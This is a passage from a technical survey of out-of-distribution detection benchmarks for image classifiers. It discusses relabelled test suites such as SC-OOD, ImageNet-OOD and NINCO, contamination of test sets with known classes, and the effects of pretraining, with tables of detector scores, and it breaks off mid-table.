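The outside images also included known categories. Tiny ImageNet contains six dog breeds, including golden retrievers and Chihuahuas, and three kinds of cat. The usual test counted them all as OOD for a classifier whose ten labels include "dog" and "cat", so a detector had to separate CIFAR's dogs from ImageNet's dogs to get a perfect score. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, called this goal impractical. A detector that achieved it would make a classifier reject ordinary dogs from any source other than its training set.

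Their replacement, SC-OOD, sorts test images by what they show rather than by which dataset they come from. First they marked as ID all images from classes in the outside datasets that match a known category. Then they searched the remaining images for known objects with unrelated labels, such as a dog in an image labeled "bucket". With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, this moved roughly an eighth of the Tiny ImageNet test images to the ID side.

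Three published detectors that had looked almost perfect on the old version of the test wrongly accepted more than half of the OOD images on SC-OOD. The relabelling caused only a small part of this drop in performance. Yang and colleagues had made two other changes, and they published the results after each step. The table gives FPR@95 in percent (lower is better). MCD is a detector that trains two output layers to disagree about OOD images.

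| Version of the Tiny ImageNet test | ODIN | Energy | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test images | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Validation images instead | 14.3 | 22.8 | 59.1 |
| Smoother resizing | 49.9 | 45.6 | 61.5 |
| Known categories relabelled | 55.0 | 50.6 | 68.6 |

Relabelling added between five and seven points. For ODIN and the energy score, AUROC even rose slightly at that step.

The resizing change hurt ODIN and the energy score far more. The old tests shrank out-of-distribution images by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies each pixel of the small image from a single pixel of the large one. The result looks grainy next to CIFAR's smooth images. Yang and colleagues switched to bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels. The objects in the images stayed the same, but the share of these images that ODIN wrongly accepted rose from 14.3% to 49.9%, so most of its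 remaining success had come from the resizing method.

The first step is harder to explain. Yang and colleagues switched to the validation images because they needed the published labels for relabelling, and they expected no particular effect. Yet MCD went from a perfect score to accepting 59% of the OOD images. They report that MCD overfits the outside images used in its training, which may partly explain the drop. They made the changes in only one order, so the share of the effect attributed to each step is approximate.

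They then compared detectors on the full SC-OOD suite for CIFAR-10, which has six outside datasets, using a single ResNet-18 design. The plain MSP baseline had the highest average AUROC, at 89.3% against 82.0% for ODIN and 83.8% for the energy score. But it had the worst FPR@95, at 58.3% against 52.0% for ODIN and 50.0% for the energy score. The relabelled suite therefore removes most of the reason to think that the newer scores are much better than MSP, though it doesn't show that MSP is the best of the three.

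Yang and colleagues also trained their own detector to accept known categories from other sources. It receives unlabelled Tiny ImageNet pictures alongside labelled CIFAR-10 ones and sorts them all into 1,000 groups by similarity. If labelled pictures of one category, such as cats, make up more than 80% of a group, the detector adds the group's unlabelled pictures to that category. It uses the remaining unlabelled pictures as the outside examples in outlier exposure. This cut FPR@95 to 36.2%, though accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.0% to 92.9%. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with Tiny ImageNet, which also supplies one of the test sets, but the method also did well on house numbers, which come from a different source.

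SC-OOD tests only whether a detector tolerates a change of dataset, such as from CIFAR dogs to ImageNet dogs. "Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection" describes that difference as negligible. The suite doesn't include foggy scenes, drawings or images from night-time cameras.

### Unseen categories from the same source

A relabelled test still takes its unseen categories from other collections. Yang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind SC-OOD, tried to remove this difference in source by taking their images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. Its makers gathered and labelled all of it in the same way, so its other categories should resemble the known ones in framing, lighting and image quality. Other hand-checked test sets, such as NINCO and OpenImage-O, use images from other sources or images collected through a different procedure.

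The shared source creates a problem of its own, because many categories in ImageNet-21K overlap with the 1,000 known ones. ImageNet-OOD, the test set that resulted, excludes a candidate category in four cases:

- It is a known category, or lies above or below one in WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings behind ImageNet's labels. "Frozen dessert" goes because it includes ice cream, which is known.
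- It lies anywhere below "organism". WordNet mixes biological ranks with everyday groupings, so it has no link between "herbivore" and the known category of cattle, although plenty of pictures of herbivores show cattle.
- It falls under the broadest reading of a known category, the rule that would exclude cats from a test of a dog-and-vehicle classifier.
- People can't reliably tell its pictures from those of a known category. Violas look like violins, and nearly every picture filed under "aqualung" shows a scuba diver.

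The last rule needed human judgement. The two rules based on WordNet links left 5,074 candidates, and checking each against every known category would have meant about five million comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared only sister categories, which share a direct parent, as "microwave" does with "coffee maker" and "oven". This left 2,874 candidates and 13,831 pairs to compare. Categories far apart in the hierarchy can still be confused, as with the aqualung and the scuba diver, so they also inspected the 1,000 candidate images closest to ImageNet-1K pictures in a network's features. The selection took about 20 hours, and a final check for mislabelled images took another six.

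ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 categories. Its "organism" rule excludes all animal species, which helps keep the set clean but leaves out the kind of unseen category that a naturalist cares about most. A detector's score on it measures performance on tools, buildings, dishes and fruit.

### What the detectors respond to

With this set, Yang and colleagues could compare the effects of a new category and a new appearance. They tested nine post-hoc detectors. Four use the logits: MSP, the energy score, the maximum logit and a score based on the cosine similarity between features and categories. Five use the features: the Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the nearest training examples (KNN), and the newer ViM, ReAct and ASH-B. They tested changes of appearance with the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, the 30,000 renditions of ImageNet-R, which include toys and tattoos, and 50,000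 sketches from ImageNet-Sketch.

One difficulty with such a comparison is that a tattoo of a goldfish may simply be further from the training data than a photograph of a zither. To allow for this, they measured how far each image was from its nearest ImageNet-1K picture, using a separate network that had learned without labels from a different photo collection. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each, so that the images in a subset had similar distances, and computed each detector's AUROC on every subset. Then they fitted a straight line to each dataset,

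AUROC = α + β × distance,

and compared the two values of α. For the energy score, the 95% interval for α was 0.850 to 0.874 on the renditions and 0.755 to 0.779 on the unseen categories. ViM and ReAct also had intervals that didn't overlap. For MSP they did overlap.

At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct reacted more strongly to a known object in an unusual style than to an unknown object in an ordinary photograph. This comparison relies on distances from one network, and because α describes the lines at distance zero, it is a fair summary only if the two lines have similar slopes. The renditions also include many pictures that the classifier gets wrong, which Jaeger and colleagues would want flagged.

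A simpler demonstration uses one ImageNet photograph of an ostrich. The classifier labelled it correctly with nearly 100% confidence, and every detector tested scored it higher than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. After Yang and colleagues zoomed the picture, the classifier still labelled it an ostrich, with 98% confidence, and MSP still ranked it above 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. But the energy score ranked it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%. One photograph is little evidence of how common this is, but it shows that a detector can rank a picture lower even when the object and the classifier's label stay the same.

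They also ran the detectors on untrained networks with random weights. Such a network has no training distribution, so they argued that a sound detector should get an AUROC of about 0.5 on everything. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but their AUROC was above 0.5 on severely blurred photographs, meaning that the detectors treated blur as unfamiliar. The AUROC was below 0.5 on severely noisy photographs, meaning that the detectors treated noise as more familiar than clean photographs, and it tended to be below 0.5 on the renditions too. This pattern appeared in five random ResNet-50 networks and mostly held for two other convolutional designs. The argument for expecting 0.5 is less convincing for a method like the Mahalanobis distance, which takes its category averages from the training images even when the network is untrained. For scores that use only the logits, the deviations from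 0.5 are hard to explain except by low-level properties of the images.

The largest comparison averaged each detector's AUROC over 13 convolutional networks. The table below gives these averages as percentages. The first two columns of scores use ordinary ImageNet photographs as the ID data. The last three use changed pictures of known categories as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD as the OOD data.

| Detector | ImageNet photos vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet photos vs ImageNet-OOD | Corrupted photos vs ImageNet-OOD | Renditions vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketches vs ImageNet-OOD |
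|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 55.4 | 36.3 | 38.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points and ViM by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B is slightly behind MSP, ViM is level with it, and no method beats MSP by more than 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues examined the pictures on which these methods disagreed most with MSP. ViM gave low scores to pictures that resemble textures, and ASH-B to pictures with a lot of text. OpenImage-O seems to contain more of both, which would explain why the gains disappear on ImageNet-OOD.

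Every figure for renditions and sketches is below 50%, so each detector would more often than not rate a random sketch of a known object as less familiar than a random photograph of an unknown one. MSP was the least affected, but its scores of 48.0% and 46.4% are no better than chance. All 13 networks were convolutional, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to vision transformers or to models trained on far more data.

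### Where the small gains came from

On ImageNet-OOD the maximum logit has a narrow lead over MSP at finding new categories. With the same images and the error label, MSP leads by 86.9% to 84.1%. The two labels disagree only about known categories, so the difference has to come from there. Yang and colleagues separated the ID images that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong:

AUROC = acc × A_right + (1 − acc) × A_wrong,

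where acc is the accuracy on ID images. A_right is the probability that a correctly classified ID image scores above an OOD image, and A_wrong is the same probability for a misclassified one.

| Comparison, AUROC in % | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified ID image vs OOD image (A_right) | 86.9 | 86.3 | 85.4 |
| Misclassified ID image vs OOD image (A_wrong) | 54.7 | 61.8 | 62.4 |
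| Correctly classified vs misclassified ID image | 86.4 | 77.7 | 76.2 |

With an accuracy of 76%, MSP scores 0.76 × 86.9 + 0.24 × 54.7 = 79.2, and the maximum logit scores 80.4. The maximum logit scores half a point lower than MSP on the images that the classifier gets right and 1.7 points higher on those it gets wrong, so its advantage comes entirely from accepting more of the misclassified images.

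Yang and colleagues rightly call this the opposite of what anyone wants from a failure detector. For the museum looking for new moths, accepting those mistakes is correct, and the extra point is a tiny but real gain. The finding is still a problem for methods usually justified by the danger of silent errors.

### Tests that include changed images on purpose

Some benchmarks now include altered images of known categories on the ID side, so that a detector loses points for flagging them. *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou, 2022) introduces such versions of three datasets. One of them, CIFAR-10-R, contains the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, five altered copies of each (two rotations, a flip, a crop and a colour change) and 95 corrupted copies of each (19 kinds of corruption at five strengths), for a total of 1.01 million images.

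The test treats one category as normal and the other nine as anomalies, the design that Ahmed and Courville advised against. Altered copies of the normal category's pictures count as normal. Khazaie and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet as detectors and scored each picture by its distance to the nearest normal training picture. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the ten categories. "Normalised" rows refer to a repair explained below.

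| Network | Features | Original images only | With altered copies | With corrupted copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Plain | 90.2 | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Normalised | 95.0 | 88.4 | 84.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Plain | 94.9 | 80.2 | 84.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | Normalised | 98.8 | 93.0 | 95.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | Plain | 99.3 | 93.9 | 92.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | Normalised | 99.4 | 94.2 | 92.5 |

The changed images lowered every score. ResNet-152, a deeper convolutional network, dropped the most, from 89.5% to 68.4%. On the version made from 30 ImageNet categories, the large transformer (ViT-L/16) lost less than 0.1 points. Its earlier training on ImageNet, which includes those 30 categories, probably helped.

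The fix is to divide each feature vector *v* by its length, *v* / ‖*v*‖, so that the distance between two images depends on the direction of their feature vectors and not on their length. Some changes, such as rotating an image by 90 degrees, alter the length considerably, and normalising removes that part of the difference. Normalising helped the smaller transformer (ViT-B/16) a lot and the larger one hardly at all.

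Khazaie and colleagues measure robustness with a generalisability score, the AUROC with the changed images minus the AUROC without them. Zero means that the changes made no difference, and a negative value means that they hurt. This score can mislead on its own. Normalising raised ResNet-50's AUROC from 82.5% to 84.1% with corrupted images and from 90.2% to 95.0% without them, yet its generalisability score got worse, from −7.7 to −10.9, because the second improvement was larger. A detector that guesses at random in both settings also scores zero, the same as an accurate detector that the changes don't affect. Any report of the score should therefore include both AUROC values.

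They also tested four published detectors with airplanes as the normal category, using copies of the pictures rotated by 90 degrees. CSI fell from 89.8% to 52.1%, close to chance, while FITYMI fell only from 99.2% to 94.6%. CSI dropped so far because it trains by treating transformed versions of normal pictures as abnormal. One category and one rotation are too little evidence to rank the four detectors, but they show that a training method can teach a detector the wrong answer for this kind of test.

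For classifiers with many categories, the corresponding design is the full-spectrum test, which counts both ordinary and changed images of known categories as ID. Zhang and colleagues included full-spectrum tracks in OpenOOD v1.5, and Yang and colleagues report that detectors did much worse on them than on the standard tracks. In 2025, the ImageNet-X family of benchmarks extended the idea to vision-language models such as CLIP. Within that family, ImageNet-X covers unseen categories and ImageNet-FS-X is the full-spectrum version.

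The ImageNet-OOD figures show how the drop arises. AUROC is an average over ID images, so the score for a mixed ID set is the weighted average of the scores for its parts. If the ID set is equal parts ordinary photographs, corrupted photographs and renditions, MSP falls from 79.8% to 61.1%, the energy score from 79.9% to 56.8%, and ViM from 79.8% to 54.0%. The three detectors, which were level on ordinary photographs, are then up to seven points apart.

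The share of changed images among the ID images can determine which detector ranks higher. The maximum logit scores 0.7 points higher than MSP on ordinary photographs but 7.6 points lower on renditions, so it loses its lead once renditions make up about 8% of the ID images. A full-spectrum benchmark has to fix some share, and its ranking may not apply to a deployed system that receives a different mix.

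### What ought to be flagged

Experiments consistently show that resizing, blur, zoom, rotation and drawing style affect detector scores, often more strongly than a new category does. This holds for both small and large images. MSP changes less than most newer scores.

Rejecting a picture that the classifier still gets right is a defect under either view. Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then counted how many correctly classified pictures the detector also rejected.

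| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |

If a camera lens fogged up, ViM would reject roughly 850 of every 1,000 pictures that the classifier recognised correctly. MSP would reject more than 500, which is also impractical.

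Whether a detector should flag pictures that the classifier gets wrong depends on what the detector is for, and measuring its scores can't settle the question. In the test by Guérin and colleagues, the network was usually wrong on the most heavily brightened images, so a monitor meant to catch its errors would usually have been right to reject them. Someone collecting pictures of new species would count each of those rejections as a false alarm, because every picture shows a known category.

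Some people want detectors to flag every change, including harmless ones. The tests for Generalized ODIN, a 2020 detector, counted all changed images as OOD, and the SC-OOD paper describes the field's older aim as a "conservative" model that rejects both changes of category and changes of appearance. This approach makes sense when a system's owner has checked it only under fixed conditions. If a hospital has approved a classifier for one scanner, images from another may deserve a second look even if the classifier's first few answers are correct.

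It isn't always clear whether a change of appearance leaves the category unchanged. Khazaie and colleagues assume that flips and rotations leave it unchanged. That is safe for CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, but mirroring a left-turn sign makes it a right-turn sign. Their motivating example is a factory that expects the same verdict on a screw whatever its orientation. This is reasonable for a machine that sorts loose screws, but a machine that checks whether screws are straight in a finished product has to give a different verdict when a screw is crooked.

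## Known classes hidden in the test images and the training data

The SC-OOD paper found CIFAR-10 classes in about an eighth of the Tiny ImageNet images that a CIFAR-10 detector was supposed to flag. The problem is larger in tests for ImageNet classifiers, because the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1K include so many everyday things that a photograph without any of them is hard to find. Inspecting the test images won't reveal every familiar category, because the network may have trained on one under the benchmark's own labels or during pretraining on a larger dataset.

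### Known objects in the standard test sets

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected about 400 random images from each dataset that researchers commonly use as OOD data for ImageNet-1K. It counted an image as contaminated if any of the 1,000 known classes appeared in it, even in the background. It ignored unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample.

| OOD dataset | Source | Images with a known object |
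|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | An earlier ImageNet edition | 26.9% |
| Textures | Patterns on various objects | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Open Images | 4.9% |
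| iNaturalist plants | Wild plants | 2.5% |

The worst and best datasets both come from the benchmark for which Huang and Li chose categories that ImageNet lacks. They probably differ because a picture of a wild plant mostly shows that plant, while a picture of a landscape can contain many kinds of objects.

Contamination is categorical when the source category overlaps with a known one. Places has a "hayfield" category and ImageNet has a "hay" category, so every good picture of a hayfield shows a known category. Contamination is incidental when the category is new but a particular picture includes a known object, such as a plane in a photograph filed under "sky" or a plate next to a table knife.

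Comparing category names can catch categorical contamination, but not reliably. Pictures filed under "police dog" in ImageNet-21K mostly show German shepherds, a known category, but the hierarchy doesn't link the two. Finding incidental contamination requires looking at each image. An earlier team removed four textures that overlap with ImageNet categories, including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", but this lowered the contaminated share of the Textures dataset only from 25.6% to 20.0%.

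These figures change the interpretation of some earlier results. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores performed close to chance on the "striped" textures, but pictures in that category often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. Some of the apparent detection failures may therefore have been zebras that the classifier recognized correctly.

Long and colleagues considered SSB-hard the most worthwhile dataset, but 41.6% of its images are contaminated. A detector that scored those images exactly like ordinary ID images and ranked all the others perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5 = 79.2%. The best real detector scored 77.2%. Contamination could therefore account for much of the gap between that detector and the probe, which scored 96.8%, because the probe trains on the outside images and can learn whatever distinguishes them from ID images. Contamination probably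 doesn't explain the whole gap, since MSP with a strong network still accepted as ID 51.0% of the images left in Bitterwolf and colleagues' sample after they removed the contaminated ones.

### How contamination punishes a better classifier

One of the outside images shows a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges in the background. "Orange" is an ImageNet category. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with a confidence above its threshold, so the detector accepted the image and the test recorded an error. A weaker ResNet-50 wrongly classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was below the threshold, so the detector rejected the image and the test recorded a success.

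If *p* is the contaminated share of a dataset, *a* the share of contaminated images that the detector accepts and *f* the share of truly unseen images that it accepts, the test reports

FPR@95 = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Suppose a detector is tested on Places, where the share of images with known objects, *p*, is 0.595. If it accepts 95% of those images and 10% of the truly unseen ones, its measured false positive rate is 0.565 + 0.041 = 60.6%. A worse detector that accepts 60% and 30% has a measured rate of 0.357 + 0.122 = 47.9%, so it ranks higher because a lower rate counts as better.

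Even a perfect detector would have a false positive rate above 50% on Places. A small ConvNeXt (a recent convolutional design) with the ViM score got 48.6%, so it must have rejected many images of known objects.

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect by scoring each sample before and after cleaning. The table gives FPR@95 in percent for a larger ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| OOD dataset | MSP, all images | MSP, cleaned | Mahalanobis, all images | Mahalanobis, cleaned |
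|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 58.3 | 35.9 | 55.3 | 28.8 |
| Species | 63.5 | 40.1 | 57.8 | 29.1 |
| Textures | 51.2 | 38.5 | 32.0 | 18.1 |
| OpenImage-O | 32.0 | 30.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 |
| iNaturalist plants | 18.0 | 16.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Cleaning makes both detectors look much better on the heavily contaminated sets and widens the gap between them. On Species, the Mahalanobis distance leads MSP by 5.7 points before cleaning and by 11.0 after.

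Known objects in the test images can also reverse the ranking of two methods. On the full Places sample, MSP narrowly beat a score that compares the angles between an image's features and the category averages, 58.3% to 59.0% (lower is better). On the cleaned sample, the angle-based score won, 30.7% to 35.9%. It had accepted more of the images that contained known objects, which counted as errors on the full sample.

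### How NINCO was built

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built their own test set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 categories. They argue that the cleaning can't be automated, because a program that could reliably filter difficult images would already be the kind of detector the test is meant to evaluate.

They took 35 candidate categories from Species, 7 from a food dataset, 3 from Places, and the rest from smaller collections and websites. They rejected a candidate if any keyword attached to a known category could also cover it. The ImageNet category "orangutan" also carries the scientific name of the Bornean species, but they still excluded the Sumatran orangutan because the plain word covers it too. They kept the northern elephant seal because it isn't a sea lion and, among other differences, has no external ears.

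They then inspected every image themselves instead of hiring annotators. Few people can remember 1,000 categories, so the screen showed the five that a vision transformer considered most likely for each image. They removed an image if any part of a known object was visible, if they couldn't decide, or if the new category was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks. Showing these categories probably made the inspection more accurate, but it may also have drawn attention to the objects that such networks recognise best, so any known objects still in NINCO are more likely to be ones that networks miss.

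Methods rank differently on NINCO than on the older datasets. For a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis distance replaced ViM as the best method, and the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, rose from sixth place to second. Cleaning can't be the only reason for these changes, because NINCO also contains different categories. The reversal on Places is better evidence of what contamination does, since both results come from the same sample.

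NINCO doesn't settle whether an image with both a known and an unknown object should count as OOD. A naturalist would want a warning about a flying fox even if there is an orange behind it, while the owner of a system that lists everything in a picture might be satisfied with "orange". SC-OOD counts images from outside datasets as ID if they contain known objects. NINCO leaves such images out, so its scores are fair under either view, but they don't predict how a detector will handle images that contain both.

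### Street scenes and object detection

Mixed scenes are the normal input in object detection, where a network draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. The typical failure is a hallucination, in which the network draws a box around an unknown object and names it as a known one.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, report that up to 13% of the objects in the OOD test sets of widely used benchmarks belong to known classes. The known-class test sets also contain unknown objects, so a detector can lose points for correctly accepting a known object in an OOD set or correctly rejecting an unknown one in a known-class set. The researchers conclude that these errors severely distort published results and contribute to high false positive rates. The 13% is a share of objects, so it isn't comparable with the shares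 of images in the ImageNet survey.

Their remedy for hallucinations changes the network itself instead of adding a separate detector. They synthesise unknown objects that resemble the known ones, then fine-tune the network to give them a low objectness, the score for whether a region contains an object worth reporting. This cut hallucinations by 91% for YOLO, a fast object detector, on the driving scenes of BDD-100K. They also applied the method to two other object detectors, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR.

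This is a large improvement in the network's behaviour, but the mislabelled tests still need correcting before anyone can compare methods on them. OpenOOD also found that training on outliers helped mainly when the test outliers resembled those used in training, which is another reason for caution.

### A training class used as the unseen one

The contaminated images in Places and Species come from outside the classifier's training set. *Decodable but Not Detectable*, a 2026 preprint by a single independent author, describes a more direct error, in which a whole category from the training set was treated as unseen.

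One detector scored an AUROC of 0.326 on a collection of scanned documents. This is well below chance, which means it usually ranked the supposedly unseen documents, which were memos, as more familiar than the known ones. But the model had trained on memos, and the detector's fit set, the ID data from which it estimates what is normal, also included them. The memos were in fact familiar, so the test counted correct rankings as errors. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance (0.555) and the distance to the nearest training examples (0.634) also scored well below their usual levels.

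The author corrected the error by replacing memos with advertisements, a category the model had never trained on, which raised the AUROC to 0.936 without retraining. The author also retrained the model from its pretrained starting point with memos removed from the data, and the same detector scored 0.911 on memos. Retraining without résumés, forms or scientific papers gave AUROCs between 0.818 and 0.891.

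The preprint turns the symptom into a diagnostic that needs no retraining of the network. It flags a test if both of these hold:

1. A simple classifier that trains on examples of both ID and OOD data separates the two with an AUROC of at least 0.95.
2. The best detector fitted on ID data alone has an AUROC below 0.65.

A category that the network trained on is easy to separate from the others when labels are available, but a detector fitted on data that includes it does not score it as unusual. The rule requires easy separation with labels so that it does not flag categories that are new but difficult. In a collection of newsgroup posts, for example, posts about Mac hardware were absent from training, and the ID-only detectors scored just 0.51 to 0.60 on them. The classifier with labels reached only 0.882, so the rule correctly did not flag them.

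To validate the rule, the author planted the error in 20 test settings and compared them with 32 clean ones. The rule caught 18 of the 20 and wrongly flagged one of the 32. Both misses involved the CIFAR-10 category "cat", on two network designs. A more reliable check keeps the network and the category fixed and only removes the category from the fit set. Removing it raised the best detector's AUROC from 0.25–0.78 to 0.81–1.00, and none of the 20 corrected settings triggered the rule.

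All 52 settings come from only four networks, and the author set the thresholds from a single real case, the original memo error. The author validated the rule on the networks' ordinary features, but on those features the rule flagged that error in only two of five runs, so a test that passes could still contain it.

The author then applied the rule to 24 standard pairs, matching each of four networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with six outside datasets. The rule flagged one pair, a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the outside data, at 0.953 and 0.635, both close to the thresholds. The author attributes the flag to the pair's difficulty, because CIFAR-10's broad categories fall within the range of CIFAR-100's finer ones and nobody had put CIFAR-10 images in the fit set.

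The audit supports only the conclusion that the usual practice of pairing separate datasets doesn't put the outside data in the fit set. The outside data can still contain known categories. One of the pairs uses STL-10 as the outside data for CIFAR-10, although the two share nine of their ten categories. The preprint treats STL-10 as a legitimate near-OOD set, and the rule didn't flag it because the detectors scored 0.77 and 0.80. The detectors evidently reacted to the change of source, as they had with the dogs in Tiny ImageNet.

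### What "unseen" means after pretraining

Most strong image classifiers today are pretrained on a large collection of images before they are trained on the categories they are meant to recognize. The network may therefore have already trained on thousands of pictures like a given test image, even if that image contains no known objects and its category is not among the classifier's labels.

Li and colleagues found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which strongly suggests that seeing the test categories in pretraining raises scores. But ImageNet-21K also teaches a network a wider range of features, which would help even with categories missing from the dataset.

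NINCO makes it possible to separate the two explanations because only 55 of its 64 categories overlap with ImageNet-21K. If exposure were the main cause, pretraining should help much more on those 55 than on the other nine, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference. They tested seven network designs both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. The FPR@95 values below, in percent, are averages over those seven.

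| Score | Categories | Without pretraining | With pretraining | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55 in ImageNet-21K | 68.9 | 55.0 | 13.9 |
| MSP | 9 not in ImageNet-21K | 72.5 | 65.4 | 7.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 55 in ImageNet-21K | 67.8 | 54.3 | 13.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 9 not in ImageNet-21K | 61.7 | 40.4 | 21.2 |

With MSP, all seven designs improved more on the exposed categories, as we would expect if exposure helps, but with the Mahalanobis distance, six of the seven improved more on the unexposed ones. Nine categories are too few for a firm conclusion, and they may differ in difficulty. But pretraining clearly helps with categories that aren't in the pretraining labels, so exposure can't explain the whole gain.

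Pretraining on a class doesn't guarantee that a detector will flag it as unknown either. A transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, which has the label "fur seal", recognised 92% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals as fur seals. The best detector in the study used a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then trained on ImageNet-1K. It accepted 98% of these pictures as known, often confusing the animals with sea lions. The final training may have weakened the network's earlier ability to tell the two apart.

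*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studied detectors that use a pretrained network's features unchanged and without category labels. Detection improved as the features got better, for both images and text, and the gap between detectors that use the features' local structure and those that use their global structure disappeared. Larger networks usually train on more data, so this trend could reflect better features, more exposure to the test classes, or both. Benchmarks of detectors may therefore increasingly rank the underlying networks, which makes it more important to know what data those networks were pretrained on.

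Isolating the effect of exposure would require two networks of the same design, pretrained on collections of equal size and variety, only one of which contained the test categories. None of these three comparisons does that. They show that pretraining matters a great deal, but not how much of a score is due to exposure.

The word "unseen" is even harder to apply to a vision-language model such as CLIP, whose user supplies the known categories as a list of words. A common detection score, much like MSP, is the highest value after applying softmax to the similarities between the image and each word.

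If the list of class names contains "bagel" but not "donut", a photograph of a donut counts as OOD. Adding "donut" to the list makes the photograph ID without changing the model. CLIP's training images almost certainly include donuts, so the test measures whether an image fits the names on the list, not whether its content is new to the model.

This exposure didn't make the task easy on NINCO. The larger of two CLIP models, used directly with a list of words, had an average FPR@95 of 67.1% with this kind of score, while a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K got 62.1% with the corresponding score. CLIP's lower classification accuracy, 74.3% against 80.4% for the ResNet-50, may be part of the reason.

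### What inspection can remove and what it can't

To remove known objects from a test set, a benchmark builder has to inspect every image. The resulting set is free of known classes only for the list of labels it was checked against. NINCO's donut images are valid OOD examples for ImageNet-1K, but a classifier with the labels "food" and "furniture" should accept them, so anyone who reuses the set with other labels has to check it again.

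Preventing contamination while taking the pictures takes less work than removing it later. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, photographed more than 3.1 million small objects, mostly foods such as grains, nuts and beans, as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. They bought pure materials, ran one category at a time and cleaned the machine after each run. They also trained classifiers on one part of the data to flag suspicious images in the rest, then checked those by hand. This works for objects that come in bulk and can be sorted beforehand, but it wouldn't work for street scenes.

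The fit-set error is the easiest to avoid. Anyone who has the list of training categories can compare it with the test categories. If a category appears in both, they need to choose another test category or retrain the network without it. The two-part rule is useful mainly when the training list is missing, for instance when an auditor receives a finished network.

Benchmark builders have little control over pretraining exposure, because users choose their own networks. Krumpl and colleagues argue that this exposure may inflate ImageNet-OOD scores. They see the same risk in the popular collections of birds, cars and aircraft, which are so small that researchers usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. A collection as large as their own could allow training from scratch. Using new photographs also rules out a network having trained on the test images themselves, but a network pretrained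 on the web has probably still trained on other pictures of wheat and almonds.

A benchmark builder can list which test categories appear in a labelled collection such as ImageNet-21K and report results separately for those that do and those that don't, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did. Nobody can produce such a list for web-scale collections that are private or hold billions of images. For these, a benchmark can only rank networks trained from scratch separately from the rest and require entrants to name their pretraining data.

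## Which unseen categories to test on

A deployed classifier could meet almost any category, and nobody can list them all, so there is no way to draw a random sample. Bitterwolf and colleagues noted this when they chose the 64 categories of NINCO, and they aimed for varied and difficult ones. Many researchers use the datasets that others have used. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reviewed 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 and found CIFAR-10 in 87% of them. They attribute such choices to convenience, and reusing datasets also makes it easier to compare results with earlier ones.

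Each way of choosing the unseen categories rests on an assumption.

| Source of the unseen categories | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Another existing dataset | Two datasets differ in the way that familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ in use |
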